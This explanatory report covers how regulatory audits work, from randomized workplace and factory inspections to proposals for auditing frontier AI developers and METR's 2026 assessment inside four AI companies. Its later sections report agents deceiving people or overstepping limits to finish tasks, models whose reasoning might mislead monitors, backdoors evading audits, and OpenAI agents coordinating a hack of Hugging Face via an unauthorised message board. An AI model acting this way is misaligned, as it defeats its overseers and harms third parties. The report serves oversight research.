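The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which avoids a serious problem with employers' own injury logs. In the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, similar plants reported more than twice as many injuries as before, according to the Daily Herald. They had presumably started keeping better records, but anyone who relied on the logs would have concluded that enforcement caused injuries. AI regulators could make the same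 mistake if they count the incidents companies report, because stricter enforcement might well make that number rise.

The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. According to the researchers, quoted in HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, the study included workplaces that Cal/OSHA had only "attempted to randomly inspect". This makes the result more convincing, because excluding employers that avoided a visit could have made the inspected group look better than it was.

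Levine (2012) testified to Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which is a large extrapolation from 409 workplaces. The firms had only one plant each, according to D3 at Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), so a large company with a legal department might react differently. A comparison of this size could also miss a small loss of jobs.

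### Why more inspections did little in Gujarat

The Gujarat board had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as its rules required. A second experiment, which overlapped with the audit reform, gave it the resources for extra inspections. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how researchers randomly picked 481 of 960 highly polluting factories for more visits. Each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The board could not choose which of the 481 got the extra visits.

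The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) think this was because the extra visits were poorly targeted, as random visits found fewer extreme violators than those the board chose. When the board used its own judgement, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers modelled the board's choices and used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. In their simulations, inspections targeted by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

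The Gujarat result conflicts with the Californian one less than it seems to. Levine and colleagues compared workplaces that were randomly inspected with workplaces that were not, whereas the Gujarat experiment added visits to a system that already targeted the worst cases. The Gujarat board also seldom imposed its harshest penalties for moderate violations, so the owner of an ordinary factory had little to fear from an extra visit. The industries, countries and outcomes were different too, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

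The result is a good argument for letting regulators choose their targets, but only if they have some idea where violations are likely. Duflo and colleagues found that even the Gujarat board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information. New York's DCWP, which relied on complaints, had even less information.

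Random inspections might deter fewer violations per visit than well-targeted ones, but they would still be useful in New York, where researchers couldn't tell how many employers the audit law covered or how many were breaking it. Officials with the power to inspect a random sample of employers could estimate both numbers.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use a mathematical model of AI companies and their auditors to argue that it would backfire if a government paid auditors a bounty for each violation they catch to keep them from going easy on the companies that pay them.

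In the model, companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that neglects safety gets there faster but risks a disaster. Auditors choose first whether to be good or bad at their job. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but must spend one unit of money on better tools and staff. A bad one spends nothing and catches nobody. The government can't tell them apart, but the companies can, and may behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

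Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Companies operate safely when a good auditor is watching, so that auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent. A bad auditor breaks even. Auditors copy whoever does better, so eventually most of them are bad and companies stop operating safely. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the good auditor still has nobody to catch.

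Bova et al. propose paying every auditor up front and taking the money back if the government later finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows each auditor's profit when companies act safely only when a good auditor is checking them.

| Payment | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee of 1.2, returned after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

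The fee only needs to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well. In the model, combining the fee with bounties makes the audit market collapse, even if bounties make up only 20% of the payments. Bounties would also give auditors a reason to invent or exaggerate violations.

Bova et al. call the bounties "Adversarial Incentives", but their argument against them doesn't extend to all adversarial regulation, since salaried inspectors are still paid when everyone obeys the law. The fee scheme itself depends on a capable regulator, because someone other than the auditor has to discover the violations that the auditor missed. In the model, a government regulator that was as good as the auditors at detection deterred unsafe behaviour more reliably than they did. It also slowed companies down when the risks were too low to justify it, but largely because the model assumes that the regulator, unlike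 the auditors, never relaxes.

The model is less persuasive than the experiments because its results follow from the assumptions Bova et al. chose. It has 50 AI companies, and auditing works less well when they reduce the number to ten, closer to the number of frontier developers. It also leaves out collusion between auditors and companies, although the Gujarat auditors' main failing was reporting what their clients wanted. Still, the factory experiment gives the proposal some support. Auditors there earned more when their readings matched the re-checks, so they could make money from an accurate report on a clean factory.

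### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform relied on three things that AI audits often lack: an agreed measure of pollution, a legal limit, and a second measurement that could show an auditor was wrong. Some AI audits come close to meeting these conditions. Another team can check a face analysis program's error rate on a fixed set of photographs, as happened in the re-test of *Gender Shades*. An auditor who has the hiring records can calculate an impact ratio with simple arithmetic. Staff of the New York State Comptroller in effect re-checked audits when they repeated the DCWP's review of published bias audits and found far more potential problems. In the EU, officials could easily have someone repeat an auditor's measurement of how long a platform takes to answer complaints.

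AI models can be easier to re-check than smoke, which is gone by the time a second team arrives. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so another auditor could repeat a test on it months later, running it several times to account for some variation in the answers. The developer would have to keep the right version and let the second auditor use it. Re-checking the live product is less reliable because the company may have changed it since the first audit.

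Re-checks work much less well for the broader questions, such as whether a platform has done enough about risks to elections, because no instrument measures the answer. If two auditors disagree, the one who thinks the platform has done enough may be dishonest, careless or more easily satisfied. A regulator that docked that auditor's pay would be enforcing its own opinion, and auditors would learn to guess that opinion. Raji and colleagues point to a similar problem in audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records. These audits cover everything from global warming to executive pay, and a company can be certified without improving its practices.

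The effect of audits on rare disasters is even harder to measure. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9% drop in workplace injuries because injuries were common, but nobody can measure such a drop in a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Bova et al. acknowledge that if audits work, there may be too few incidents to show which auditors are any good. Regulators could test whether auditors spot smaller faults, but an auditor who is good at finding minor bugs may not be good at finding dangerous abilities.

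Proposals to change who appoints and pays AI auditors also face a practical problem if they assign auditors at random. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms doing fairly standard work, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed. A frontier developer's systems take much longer to understand than a boiler chimney, and fewer people are qualified to examine them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing, assignments should last longer than a year. Longer assignments would also give the auditor and the client more time to become friendly.

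Finally, accurate reports mattered in Gujarat because the board was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories at least once. The European Commission has comparable power over large platforms and has begun to use it. New York's audit law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an accurate audit showing very low ratios would give the DCWP no grounds for a penalty.

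## A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Auditors of frontier developers have no agreed measure like Gujarat's pollution limits, and they must also decide which parts of the company to examine. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and colleagues published a detailed proposal for these audits in January 2026. It came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that Brundage had co-founded the year before.

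Under the proposal, independent experts would verify what a frontier developer claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would need information that the developer doesn't publish. A developer counts as "frontier" if its general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best. The proposal mainly concerns developers that keep their models' weights private.

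Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which would presumably get more work if it succeeded. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI doesn't intend to become a large auditor. It plans to research auditing methods, help to write standards and run pilot audits. Its donors include foundations, a company that works on AI insurance, and some current and former employees of frontier developers. Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models, a kind of tie that the proposal would have auditors disclose.

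### Why audit the whole company

Suppose an auditor tests a company's best-known chatbot and finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. The finding can be correct and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The company probably runs many other models, including research versions and internal tools with fewer safeguards than the public product. It may also change the chatbot's settings after the audit, such as by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter, without changing the underlying model. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat carries it out as part of a larger automated system. The company may also protect its public service well but secure the model's weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights can run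 the model without any of the safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

The proposal therefore has auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of a company's chip use could reveal a large training run it had not disclosed. Interviews could show whether staff follow the release policy or skip steps when a deadline approaches.

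The opposite danger is that auditors who examine an organisation can end up checking its paperwork, as seems to have happened when FTI faulted X's procedures on deceptive design but not its blue checkmark. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test the models directly as well as examine the company. This would help, but an auditor with a fixed budget who spends more time on one has less for the other.

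### What the audits would cover

The proposal lists four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as using a model to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes important files, or a system that resists human control.
- Failures of information security, including theft of model weights or customers' data and sabotage of the models.
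- "Emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that arise from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or delusions that it encourages.

Brundage and colleagues tested the list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. This is a fair test of whether the list covers familiar problems, but it can't show whether the list covers a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

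They left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, because these are hard to link to one company's actions. Existing rules leave out more. By their comparison, California's and New York's laws on frontier developers fully cover only information security and don't cover the social harms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers the first three categories and partly covers the social harms. An auditor who checked only compliance with the California law could therefore ignore a chatbot that reinforced its users' delusions.

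### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, since two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. The level doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is favourable, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

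| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Some of the models' internals; detailed safety documents; incident records; staff interviews | Months at least | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
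| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | Full access to every model, training data, records of computing use and internal messages about safety | Several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | All activities, on the assumption that the company may cheat | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuous | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

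At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing produced "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call such a check an audit. They count among the earliest examples a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage, carried out by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

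An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company described them accurately. The auditor can also remove all the safeguards, compare written policies with records of decisions, and check that the model under test is the one customers use. This should catch careless work and companies that published only their favourable results, but it probably wouldn't catch a secret training run.

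At AAL-3, several auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and can examine anything they choose. Someone other than the company has to pay them. The group says that higher levels may be appropriate where a company has strong incentives to cut corners, but expects that a very suspicious outsider still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Auditors would make unannounced inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, and they think governments would probably have to take part.

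According to the proposal, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. In January 2026 the group thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would become achievable by about the middle of the year. It gave very tentative dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, and only if large investments began soon. The main obstacle is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can read every document the company provides without learning about a model it left out, and an employee can carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

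Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. Audits at either level can detect mistakes but are unlikely to detect fraud. This is a serious limit, because much of the case for adversarial regulation depends on companies having reasons to hide things. They present audits as an addition to regulation, and audits at these levels clearly need that regulation, because a regulator that can demand documents and punish false statements gives a company a reason to tell its auditor the truth.

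### Independence and the expiry of findings

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists, and that giving one institution all the power to examine AI developers would be risky.

Under the proposal, lead auditors couldn't directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. This is a compromise, because many people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them, and a complete ban might leave too few auditors. The proposal also calls for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for a strict separation between auditing and consulting. Auditing firms in other fields try to avoid earning more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client, but that could be hard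 to copy in an industry with so few clients. No fee could depend on the audit's result, and the group would prefer that the company not pay its auditor directly.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. A new body would inspect the auditors and could take away their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

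Under the proposal, auditors would also state which model version, safety settings and type of deployment each conclusion applies to. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower status until somebody reviewed it. Auditors would check things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the live product continuously.

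This suits AI much better than the fixed yearly cycle of the European platform audits, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to invalidate a finding. A company that adjusts its product every few days would hardly ever have a valid finding under a strict threshold. Under a loose one, it could change the product substantially through a series of small updates and keep its finding.

### AEF-1 and the pilots

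Some of the independence rules already appear in AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that evaluate AI models. AVERI is a founding member, and some of its staff helped to write the standard. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 mainly concerns the terms on which evaluators work. They must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their payment can't depend on their findings. They choose their own methods instead of just confirming the developer's. Readers should be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer put on access and publication.

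These terms address a weakness in existing arrangements, where developers have usually negotiated a separate confidential contract with each evaluator and some don't name the evaluators they use. But an evaluation can meet all the terms and still provide little evidence about whether a model is safe. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for audits. The gold standard would specify, for example, when a company must tell auditors how it trained a model and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

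AVERI was planning pilot audits with companies when it launched. METR's 2026 assessment inside four AI companies gave outsiders some practical experience with this kind of work.

### The dispute over access

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators of frontier models still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often had only days. Some developers updated a model during testing, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Whether better black-box access would be enough is disputed.

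Casper and colleagues think auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. A language model can receive so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction, and they have to guess which ones matter. They will probably miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Auditors with white-box access, who can see the model's internals, can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this on open models, then used the attacks on the closed ones. This is good evidence for white-box methods, although it also shows that outsiders can sometimes get their benefits without white-box access to the product itself.

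Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Comparing its answers can reveal examples of this but can't rule it out. Finding that nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence that it treats them alike. Access to documents and data also helps auditors. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

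In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. They point out that developers can produce very different models from the same training data or with the same training method, so an auditor can't tell how a model behaves from its data or method alone and has to test it. They compare such testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, work on different companies' models with little adjustment, and can cover situations that haven't arisen yet.

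Cen and Alur don't claim that such tests are always enough. The tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread more emotional content. An auditor who had seen Facebook's training procedure might have asked the company to justify that weighting.

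Casper and colleagues also use black-box tests, and Cen and Alur agree that auditors sometimes need deeper access. The two sides differ mainly over where to start. Casper and colleagues argue that closer scrutiny calls for deeper access, while Cen and Alur want the auditor to ask first whether queries can answer the question.

Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor chooses a requirement, a starting presumption and an acceptable risk of error, then works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. Presuming that the company doesn't comply gives it a reason to share evidence, whereas if the auditor presumes compliance, missing evidence counts in the company's favour. Further access is justified when black-box tests can't supply the evidence needed. Those tests would probably be enough to calculate New York's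 impact ratio, provided the auditor has a realistic set of applicants. An auditor checking whether a model still retains someone's private data may need more than black-box access.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a standard says that a chatbot may give dangerous help in at most one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. An auditor sends it a random sample of such requests and it fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

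(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean tests. A single failure among those 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the auditor would then need about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to meet the one-in-10,000 standard.

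The auditor's starting presumption makes a big difference. If the auditor has time for only 1,000 tests and the chatbot fails twice as often as the standard allows, it would still pass them all about 82% of the time. An auditor who presumed compliance would then approve it, but one who presumed noncompliance would not, because 1,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit.

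Even 30,000 clean tests apply only to the situations the auditor sampled. Short questions in English provide very little evidence about long conversations, other languages or an agent that works alone for a day. The tests also have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of each of 100 questions don't count as 30,000 tests. AI systems may also behave differently when someone is testing them. And people who want to misuse a chatbot keep looking for a request that works, rather than choosing requests at random.

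White-box access is most useful against this last problem, because it lets the auditor search for failures deliberately too. But an unsuccessful search doesn't establish a clear upper bound, since its value as evidence depends on how good the search was. Casper and colleagues think understanding a model's internal workings could support stronger conclusions, though in 2024 they called doing this thoroughly for large models an open challenge. A careful auditor would want both random tests and deliberate searches, because they provide different information.

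### When the auditor is also an AI

Somebody has to judge the 30,000 answers. A human expert spending ten minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, so auditors will be tempted to give the job to another AI model. Brundage and colleagues favour automating audits where possible, and suggest that AI could summarise documents too sensitive for auditors to read in full. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so the auditor might well use the same model as the company it is auditing, or a closely related one.

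Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, explain why this is risky. Two systems built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots. If each misses a share p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the company's system and the auditor's each miss 10% of faults, the company's system misses 100 out of every 1,000. If their misses are independent, the auditor's system catches 90 of those 100, and 1% of all faults go undetected. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, it catches only 45, and 5.5% go undetected. At a correlation of 1, it catches none.

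Adding more AI auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. In the same framework, n auditors are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so if the correlation ρ is 0.5, even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. Using different companies' models also has limited benefit. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, though those judges were grading AI-written text and the result may not hold for audits.

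The proposal recommends using a conventional program with fixed rules for the most important checks and having a named human sign the conclusion. Each audit would also be graded on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the developer, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence, with the lowest of the three grades becoming the overall grade. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get a zero if the auditor used the developer's own model to review the developer's unverified account.

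The lowest-grade rule is useful as a warning but discards information. In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's examples, an outside firm gets a zero for using the auditee's model family, even though it has tamper-evident records and would expose 90% of altered logs. It would expose only about 9% of the other kinds of fault. These percentages, like the correlation of 0.5, are assumptions or follow from assumptions, and nobody measured them in real audits.

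### Cost, secrecy, standards and speed

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In response to worries about cost, they say that lower levels may be enough where a mistaken conclusion would do less harm, and that automation could make some of the work cheaper. A leading developer can surely afford these fees. It may care more about the months an AAL-2 audit takes, especially if a competitor skips the audit and releases its model first. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every frontier developer to take part. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, particularly for health and defence, but acknowledge that this wouldn't reach a developer that sells nothing to governments.

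Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model in depth without its weights leaving the company's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one, or work in a secure room on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts could include penalties for leaks. The company's own employees may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Brundage and colleagues add that companies could split the most sensitive information among several auditors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other during an evaluation, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

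These answers work well for the weights, which an auditor can use without copying, but less well for training methods, because an auditor can't forget how a company trains its models. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably a developer's most valuable secret.

The lack of standards is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no detailed, generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. For now, they want auditors to use the company's own policies, the law and current best practice. This gives auditors a starting point, but a company that promises little can easily pass an audit against its own policies. The group agrees that verifying trivial claims has limited value, which is why it wants auditors to apply outside standards too.

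Work on the evaluation part has advanced since. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects such shared practices to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. That would help an auditor measure a dangerous ability reliably, but someone would still have to decide what level of it is unacceptable.

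The developers themselves are more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a supplement to companies' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". The company would presumably decide when an assessment is appropriate, and it could leave out the systems that most need one.

Finally, standards usually take years to revise, while AI models change within months, so Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit stable and let the methods change. Companies will train their models to pass the tests if these are too rigid, and look for the most lenient auditor if they are too flexible. Expiring findings and automatic monitoring are meant to deal with changes between audits, but extensive monitoring belongs to AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues don't consider feasible yet. An AAL-2 auditor can confirm that customers are using the model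 it tested and will have some warning of later changes, but may not notice a new internal model that the company never mentioned.

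## METR's 2026 assessment inside four AI companies

In February 2026, a month after Brundage and colleagues published their proposal, METR started a smaller exercise of a similar kind inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the companies could lose control of the AI agents they use internally. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. METR published its findings in May in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies took part voluntarily, and METR could not compel them to answer its questions.

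### Who METR is

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that began inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It has also received money from the British government's UK AISI and earns a little from advising the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and, unlike AVERI, turns down donations from people who work at frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

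METR accepts extensive free access to the companies' models. It doesn't need the companies' money, but it can't do this work without their cooperation.

That makes METR a third party in the strict sense, but it is less clear whether its work counts as auditing. Before this exercise, METR had clarified that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful accountability. In the Frontier Risk Report, it answered a factual question about the four companies and didn't measure them against a law or a published policy, which is closer to an evaluation than an audit. METR's separate reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports are closer to audits, because in them METR checks the company's claims.

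### How the assessment worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

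METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts from its report METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits, for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

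The exercise covered companies instead of particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was near. This suits the risk in question, because a developer can use a model to work on the company's own code long before selling the model, so a test just before release may come too late. Judging by the access METR got, the exercise probably falls around the two lowest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels.

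The companies also had to trust METR with their secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, but the key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

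### What METR tested and what the companies told it

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to keep a large one hidden or running once the company seriously tried to stop it.

The conclusion has three parts, and METR's own tests support some better than others. The table draws on the summary of evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

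| Question | METR's own tests | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents in their work |
| Motive: would they try something harmful? | Cases of cheating in METR's tasks | Incidents reported privately; how training rewarded the models |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Experiments on the models' written reasoning; a test of Anthropic's monitoring | How the models and the monitoring systems were built |

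The evidence on cheating is fairly solid. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. This second finding is weaker because it depends on what the companies had noticed and chose to report.

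The companies' statements mattered most for the question of monitoring. METR argued that the best models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably catch a harmful plan. It tested part of this by measuring how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. But the argument also depends on the reasoning being honest, and training a model to write reasoning that looks good might lead it to write reasoning that misleads the monitor. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and METR ran some experiments on how misleading it could be. To check the statement itself, METR would have needed to review the companies' training records.

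Anthropic was the only company whose monitoring METR tested from inside during the assessment. A METR researcher spent three weeks there acting as a misbehaving AI and found several new weaknesses, although METR thought they would be very hard for current models to exploit. An Anthropic employee had arranged this test separately from the risk assessment. A similar three-week test at OpenAI, whose results METR published in October 2026, also found new vulnerabilities. It would be surprising if Google's and Meta's systems had none, but in the spring METR relied mostly on those companies' own accounts.

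METR would also have had trouble detecting whether a company had withheld its best model. This matters more for the reassuring part of the conclusion than for the worrying part, because a stronger hidden model could only mean that the agents were more capable than METR thought.

### What the companies could refuse

Until it approved non-public information for the report, any company could leave the pilot without anyone being told. METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". The option to leave probably helped persuade four competitors to join something untried, but it also prevents readers from knowing how many companies started. If six had joined and the two with the worst results had dropped out, the public would have seen the same four names. There is no sign that this happened. If silent exit became normal, though, the published assessments would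 gradually describe only the companies that were happy with their results.

The companies could also have METR remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR's main protection against abuse was a redaction statement, which told readers whether anything removed had been important to its conclusions. It said that nothing important was missing except where the report noted it. The statement is useful because readers who can't see the evidence learn whether an important part is missing, but it depends on METR's judgement of what is important. METR removed some details that supported its main claims without noting their removal, because it didn't think their loss affected the conclusions enough.

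METR also held back for its own reasons. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that this influenced how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That is understandable, since the company that came out worst might not have taken part again, but avoiding comparisons gives up a kind of pressure that seems to have worked in *Gender Shades*.

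A commenter on the summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This was probably true in the spring, but it may have become less true later in the year, when a series of incidents with misbehaving agents gave the companies more use for an outsider's opinion.

### Testing by governments

Governments also test frontier models, and the developers' consent matters there too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this testing. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them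 on unreleased models.

CAISI has some advantages over METR. Developers may give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model could do for someone who got past them. It can also call on specialists from across the government and test in classified settings. This probably matters a lot for weapons, where the people who know what would be dangerous often can't tell a non-profit. But its agreements with developers are about models and national security, while METR also looked at how companies used and monitored their agents. The agreements aim at voluntary improvements to the products, and the public can't read the results of classified tests.

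UK AISI does similar testing, but developers can decline it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models in future. Semafor also reported that the Trump administration had refused to publish its AI security framework, which groups on both the left and the right had asked to see. Government testing is therefore not necessarily compulsory or open, the two qualities METR's pilot most obviously lacked.

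### From a pilot to staff on site

METR had predicted that within months, rogue deployments would become harder to stop. That summer, agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The incident may or may not fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but it made the warning look reasonable.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher then worked at OpenAI for only six days in total to find out what the agents had been doing and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, with a statement that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models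 involved and reproduce what they did, and a search of the training data for similar incidents.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and called on other frontier developers to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, named METR as the first team to get such access.

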